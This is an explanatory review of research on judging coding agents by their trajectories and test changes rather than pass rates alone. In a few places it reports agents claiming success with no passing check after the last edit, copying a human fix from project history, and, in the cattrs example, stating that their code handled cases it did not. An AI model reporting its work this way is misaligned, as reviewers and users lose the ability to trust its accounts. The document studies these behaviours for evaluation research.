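Under the pass rule, a patch that fixes nine of ten failing tests scores 0, as does a patch that breaks a hundred passing tests. METR's maintainers judged by hand how close a patch was to mergeable, but measuring progress from test results takes much less work.

The share of tests that pass is a poor measure of partial progress. On a task with one evaluation test and 51 regression tests, an empty patch passes 51 of 52, or 98%. Counting only the evaluation tests avoids this, but most SWE-bench tasks have just one, so partial credit is impossible on them.

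### Tests fixed and tests broken

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, counted the net change in failing tests, which they call regression reduction. If $F_{\text{before}}$ tests fail before the patch and $F_{\text{after}}$ fail with it in place, then

$$\text{regression reduction} = F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{after}} .$$

A patch that fixes three failing tests scores +3. If it also breaks five others, it scores −2.

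Four agents tried to fix 404 bugs whose human fixes change at least two separate blocks of code. Of these bugs, 372 came from Java projects and 32 from SWE-bench Verified. The agents could run the failing tests as they worked, so their success rates cannot be compared with SWE-bench scores.

| Agent and model | All tests passed | Average regression reduction | Fewer tests failing | No change | More tests failing |
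|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | +2.17 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.4% | +2.16 | 90.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | −2.10 | 47.8% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | −1.50 | 31.6% | 58.1% | 10.4% |

Gemini CLI and Qwen Code increased the number of failing tests in only 10 to 11% of attempts, but a few very bad patches dominate their averages. Qwen Code's worst patch raised the number of failing tests by 543, and without it the agent's average change would be about −0.1. Nashid and colleagues' conclusion that the two agents introduce one or two new test failures per attempt therefore describes very few actual attempts.

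Partial progress was rare. Qwen Code reduced the number of failing tests on 125 bugs, but it passed every test on 109, so only about 16 of its failed patches were partial improvements. For these bugs, counting failing tests mostly distinguishes failed patches that leave the count unchanged from those that increase it. The most damaging patches are also the easiest to notice, because anyone who runs the existing tests will see hundreds of new failures.

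Under a net count, a patch that fixes five tests and breaks five others scores 0, the same as an empty patch, so it would be clearer to report fixed and broken tests separately. The average also leaves out patches that do not compile, which were 25 of 404 for Gemini CLI.

### AgentLens and the "lucky pass"

Test results cover only the final patch, while the trajectory records the steps the agent took to produce it. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores those steps. The study started with 2,614 OpenHands trajectories from eight models on 60 Verified tasks. The method needs at least five successful trajectories per task, which left 47 tasks and 1,815 trajectories, 1,136 of them successful.

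AgentLens first labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. Running `pytest` counts as checking and `grep` as exploring. Opening a file usually counts as exploring before the agent has edited it and as checking afterwards. These labels matched the consensus of five engineers and two language models on 93.8% of 192 sample steps.

It then merges five successful trajectories for the same task into a branching reference. If two agents open the same file and then edit different functions, the reference has one shared step followed by two branches. Steps can match without being identical, for example if two agents read overlapping parts of a file. The reference used to score a trajectory never includes that trajectory.

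Finally, AgentLens compares the new trajectory with the reference and gives it a score from 0 to 100:

$$q = 0.25\,C + 0.25\,H + 0.18\,S + 0.12\,W + 0.10\,A + 0.10\,O .$$

Each ingredient also runs from 0 to 100:

- $C$ is the share of steps on the closest reference path that the agent also took;
- $H$ is coherence, which rewards moving forward from exploring to editing to checking;
- $S$ is the share of the reference's kinds of step that the agent matched at least once;
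- $W$ is how similar the order of those kinds of step is;
- $A$ is how well the individual steps match the reference in content and order;
- $O$ is 100 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails.

Coherence depends on the numbers of forward moves $f$, backward moves $b$ and blind retries $r$ among all $n$ transitions between steps:

$$H = 100 \times \frac{f}{f+b} \times \left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right).$$

An agent with 6 forward moves, 2 backward moves and 4 blind retries among 12 transitions gets 100 × 0.75 × 0.67, or 50.

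Sahoo and colleagues call a successful trajectory ideal if it scores at least 70, solid if it scores from 47 to just under 70, and a lucky pass if it scores below 47. Of the successful trajectories, 20.2% were ideal, 69.1% were solid and 10.7% (122) were lucky passes.

| Model | Resolved rate | Average score of successful trajectories | Lucky share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
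| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

The researchers chose the weights and cutoffs themselves. They set the lower cutoff, 47, at the value that best separated passes from failures in an earlier set of trajectories, but those trajectories were graded with a different score that had different components and weights. There is no evidence that 47 on the new scale separates skill from luck. They describe the upper cutoff, 70, as a reporting convention.

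A lucky pass can still be a good patch. Of the 122, AgentLens classes 15 as valid solutions that took an unusual route, and excluding them lowers the lucky share to 9.4%. Another 19 averaged only 3.2 steps with no check at the end, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of them. Skipping the tests is risky, but a strong model that fixes an obvious fault in three steps wasn't necessarily lucky.

Lucky passes also don't generally involve more flailing than ideal ones. The agent looped back over earlier work in 18.0% of lucky passes and 47.6% of ideal ones, perhaps because ideal runs were longer. Blind retries were also slightly less common in lucky passes, but wasted more steps when they happened. In nearly all lucky passes, the agent left the reference route early and skipped some of its checking steps.

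AgentLens labels 41 of the lucky passes "incomplete" and attributes their acceptance to weak tests. The researchers inferred this from the recorded steps and did not run stricter tests on the patches. In one of their examples, a task from Requests, a Python library for web requests, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug and never edited the program, yet the trajectory counts as a pass. This points to a problem other than weak tests, because either the record is missing an edit or the verdict is wrong. The task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes.

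### What failed runs have in common

In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) compared successful runs with failed ones. They ran five combinations of model and harness once on every Verified task, producing 2,500 trajectories. Their tool, TraceProbe, sorts the steps in each log into nine types of action and searches for fixed patterns.

| Pattern | Resolved runs | Failed runs | Tasks under 15 minutes | Tasks over 1 hour |
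|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more searches or reads in a row, with no edit or check | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34.2% | 67.6% |
| Same file read three times within ten actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% | 25.5% | 51.6% |
| No check after the last edit in the final five actions | 63.2% | 58.2% | 60.1% | 63.1% |
| Claim of success with no passing check after the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

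Long searches are the clearest warning sign of failure, but search length is more closely related to task difficulty than to outcome. Agents search longer on hard tasks and also fail them more often, so the searching may not cause the failures. Agents skipped a final check slightly more often in successful runs than in failed ones, although skipping it looks like an obvious mistake.

The figures for claims of success may be unreliable. TraceProbe detected a passing check in only 1.4 to 4.4% of runs, depending on the combination, although about 38% of runs had a check near the end. Either nearly all those checks failed, or TraceProbe often fails to detect passing checks.

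To control for difficulty, Shu and colleagues aligned each failed run with a successful run on the same task. They also compared the same pairs of harnesses more widely, without limiting the comparison to failures:

| Same model in two harnesses | Different files, failed runs | Different files, wider comparison | Dead ends or inefficient order, failed runs | Dead ends or inefficient order, wider comparison |
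|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex and OpenCode | 95.0% | 93.0% | 57.4% | 47.0% |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode | 38.5% | 18.6% | 38.5% | 13.6% |

With GPT-5.4, 95.0% of failed runs explored or changed different files from the successful run, but so did 93.0% of runs in the wider comparison, so this difference does little to explain the failures. With Opus 4.6, failed runs did stand out on both measures, though there were only 52 of them.

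Not all of these patterns hold on other tasks. On 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, long searches were again associated with failure. But repeatedly rereading a file after an unsuccessful edit was associated with failure on Verified and with success on Pro.

### Different ways of working behind the same score

In the same experiments, OpenCode resolved 71.6% of tasks with GLM-5 and 71.4% with Opus 4.6. GLM-5 took a median of 33 steps per task, while Opus took 17. A median of 18.1% of GLM-5's actions were reads or searches outside the files that the reference patch changes, compared with 10.2% for Opus.

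Such differences are typical. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 trajectories from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings on SWE-rebench tasks. They found 60 pairs of these combinations that used the same harness and scored within 1 percentage point of each other, and compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring and the number of test runs.

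All 60 pairs differed significantly on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. To check that this was not just variation between runs, Badertdinov and Golubev split each agent's runs into halves and compared the halves, which differed on three or more measures only 0.8% of the time. A significant difference can still be small. The software that classified the actions also agreed with a panel of six language models on only 82.4% of basic action types.

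Agents' habits are distinctive enough to identify them. The researchers used a profile of how an agent worked in one half of the repositories to pick out the same agent among 111 in the other half. They succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Some of this accuracy may come from agents having attempted different sets of tasks.

These records can also show what an agent does differently at a more expensive setting. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort in Claude Code from low to extra-high increased the average number of actions from 31.3 to 54.4. The share of runs in which the model looked over its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Pointless actions at the end of a run did not increase.

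### Which step caused the outcome?

Finding a difference between two runs does not show that it affected the outcome. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* that process scores mix together three separate problems: predicting the agent's next step, estimating how uncertain a task's outcome is, and finding the step that caused the outcome. They studied all three on 499 Verified tasks, where the agent only had to name the files that needed to change.

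The agent's next step was partly predictable. When the agent turned to something it had not looked at before, a predictor using the latest tool output included the right answer in its top three guesses 32.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a predictor using the dependencies between files.

How much the agent's results varied depended mainly on the task. He and colleagues restarted the agent from various points in its runs and measured the variation in results. After an adjustment for average success, the task explained 64% of the differences in this variation, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The position in the run and the type of tool explained almost none of them.

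Finding the decisive step was much harder. Let $Y$ be the final outcome and $v_t$ the expected outcome after the first $t$ steps. The contribution of step $t$ is then

$$\Delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1} .$$

If 7 of 8 restarts succeed from just before a step and 3 of 8 succeed from just after it, the step's estimated contribution is 3/8 − 7/8 = −0.5, so the step looks very harmful. But with eight restarts at each point, the standard error is about 0.2, and most single steps probably have much smaller effects than this one.

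He and colleagues restarted the agent eight times from each of 190 points in 38 tasks. Only 5.3% of the estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They conclude that this amount of rerunning could not identify single steps that matter, though such steps may exist.

Evaluators often ask a language model to name the decisive step instead, which is much cheaper. The researchers changed only whether the judge could see the steps after the one it was scoring. When the judge could see them, it chose a later step in 59 of 70 runs, with an average shift of just over half the length of the run. Two other judge models showed the same shift.

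That result shows that a judge's choice depends heavily on how much of the run it can see. It doesn't show which choice was right, because nobody knows the true cause. The judges may simply pick steps that look relevant. When the original judge saw the whole run, 90% of the steps it chose opened or revealed a correct file, compared with 41% of all steps.

Naming files is a narrower task than writing a patch, and causes may be easier to find when there is code to run. For example, Kim and colleagues resubmitted correct edits that agents had lost, which gave good evidence that the loss had caused the failure. But few failures can be tested this directly. The point where AgentLens or TraceProbe identifies a run as leaving a successful route is only a starting point in the search for the cause.

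### Giving the record to a code reviewer

A trajectory can be useful even when a reviewer doesn't know what caused the outcome. For instance, the reviewer can tell from the log of commands alone that an agent copied the human fix from the project's history. The trajectory may also contain assumptions that the reviewer can check.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. Three coding agents each attempted the 113 DeepSWE tasks, producing 339 patches. The reviewers were also AI agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol in two harnesses. To get an answer key, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each patch with the reference solution and list the problems, 882 in total. They then measured how many of these the reviewers found.

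| What the reviewer received besides the code | Problems found | Problems found that explain a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| The full trajectory | 25.9% | not reported |
| Only the messages from the user and the agent | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| The trajectory, with instructions to turn it into questions to check | 30.4% | 40.4% |

In one case, an agent was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts data into typed objects. It wrote that its new code would still apply users' custom conversion rules. The reviewer read this, tried a custom rule and found that the new code ignored it.

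Giving reviewers the full trajectory helped only a little, and they read only about a tenth of it. Reviewers did best when they extracted facts and questions from the trajectory before looking at the code. They made about as many comments this way (1,994) as with the code alone (1,945), so commenting more does not explain why they found more problems.

However, the reviewers who received only the code did not see the task description, which every version of the trajectory included. A reviewer who doesn't know what the code should do will miss unmet requirements. Luo and colleagues had no group that received only the code and the description, so some of the gain over code-only review may come from the description. This doesn't affect the comparison between the full trajectory and the prepared versions, since they all included the description.

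The 40.4% is also uncertain, because only 51 of the problems explained a failed test. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the answer key, did the reviews and decided which comments matched, so the results may partly reflect the kinds of problems that model tends to flag. Reviewers with only the code still found some problems that the best method missed. The experiment had no human reviewers, who may have less patience for reading an agent's notes.
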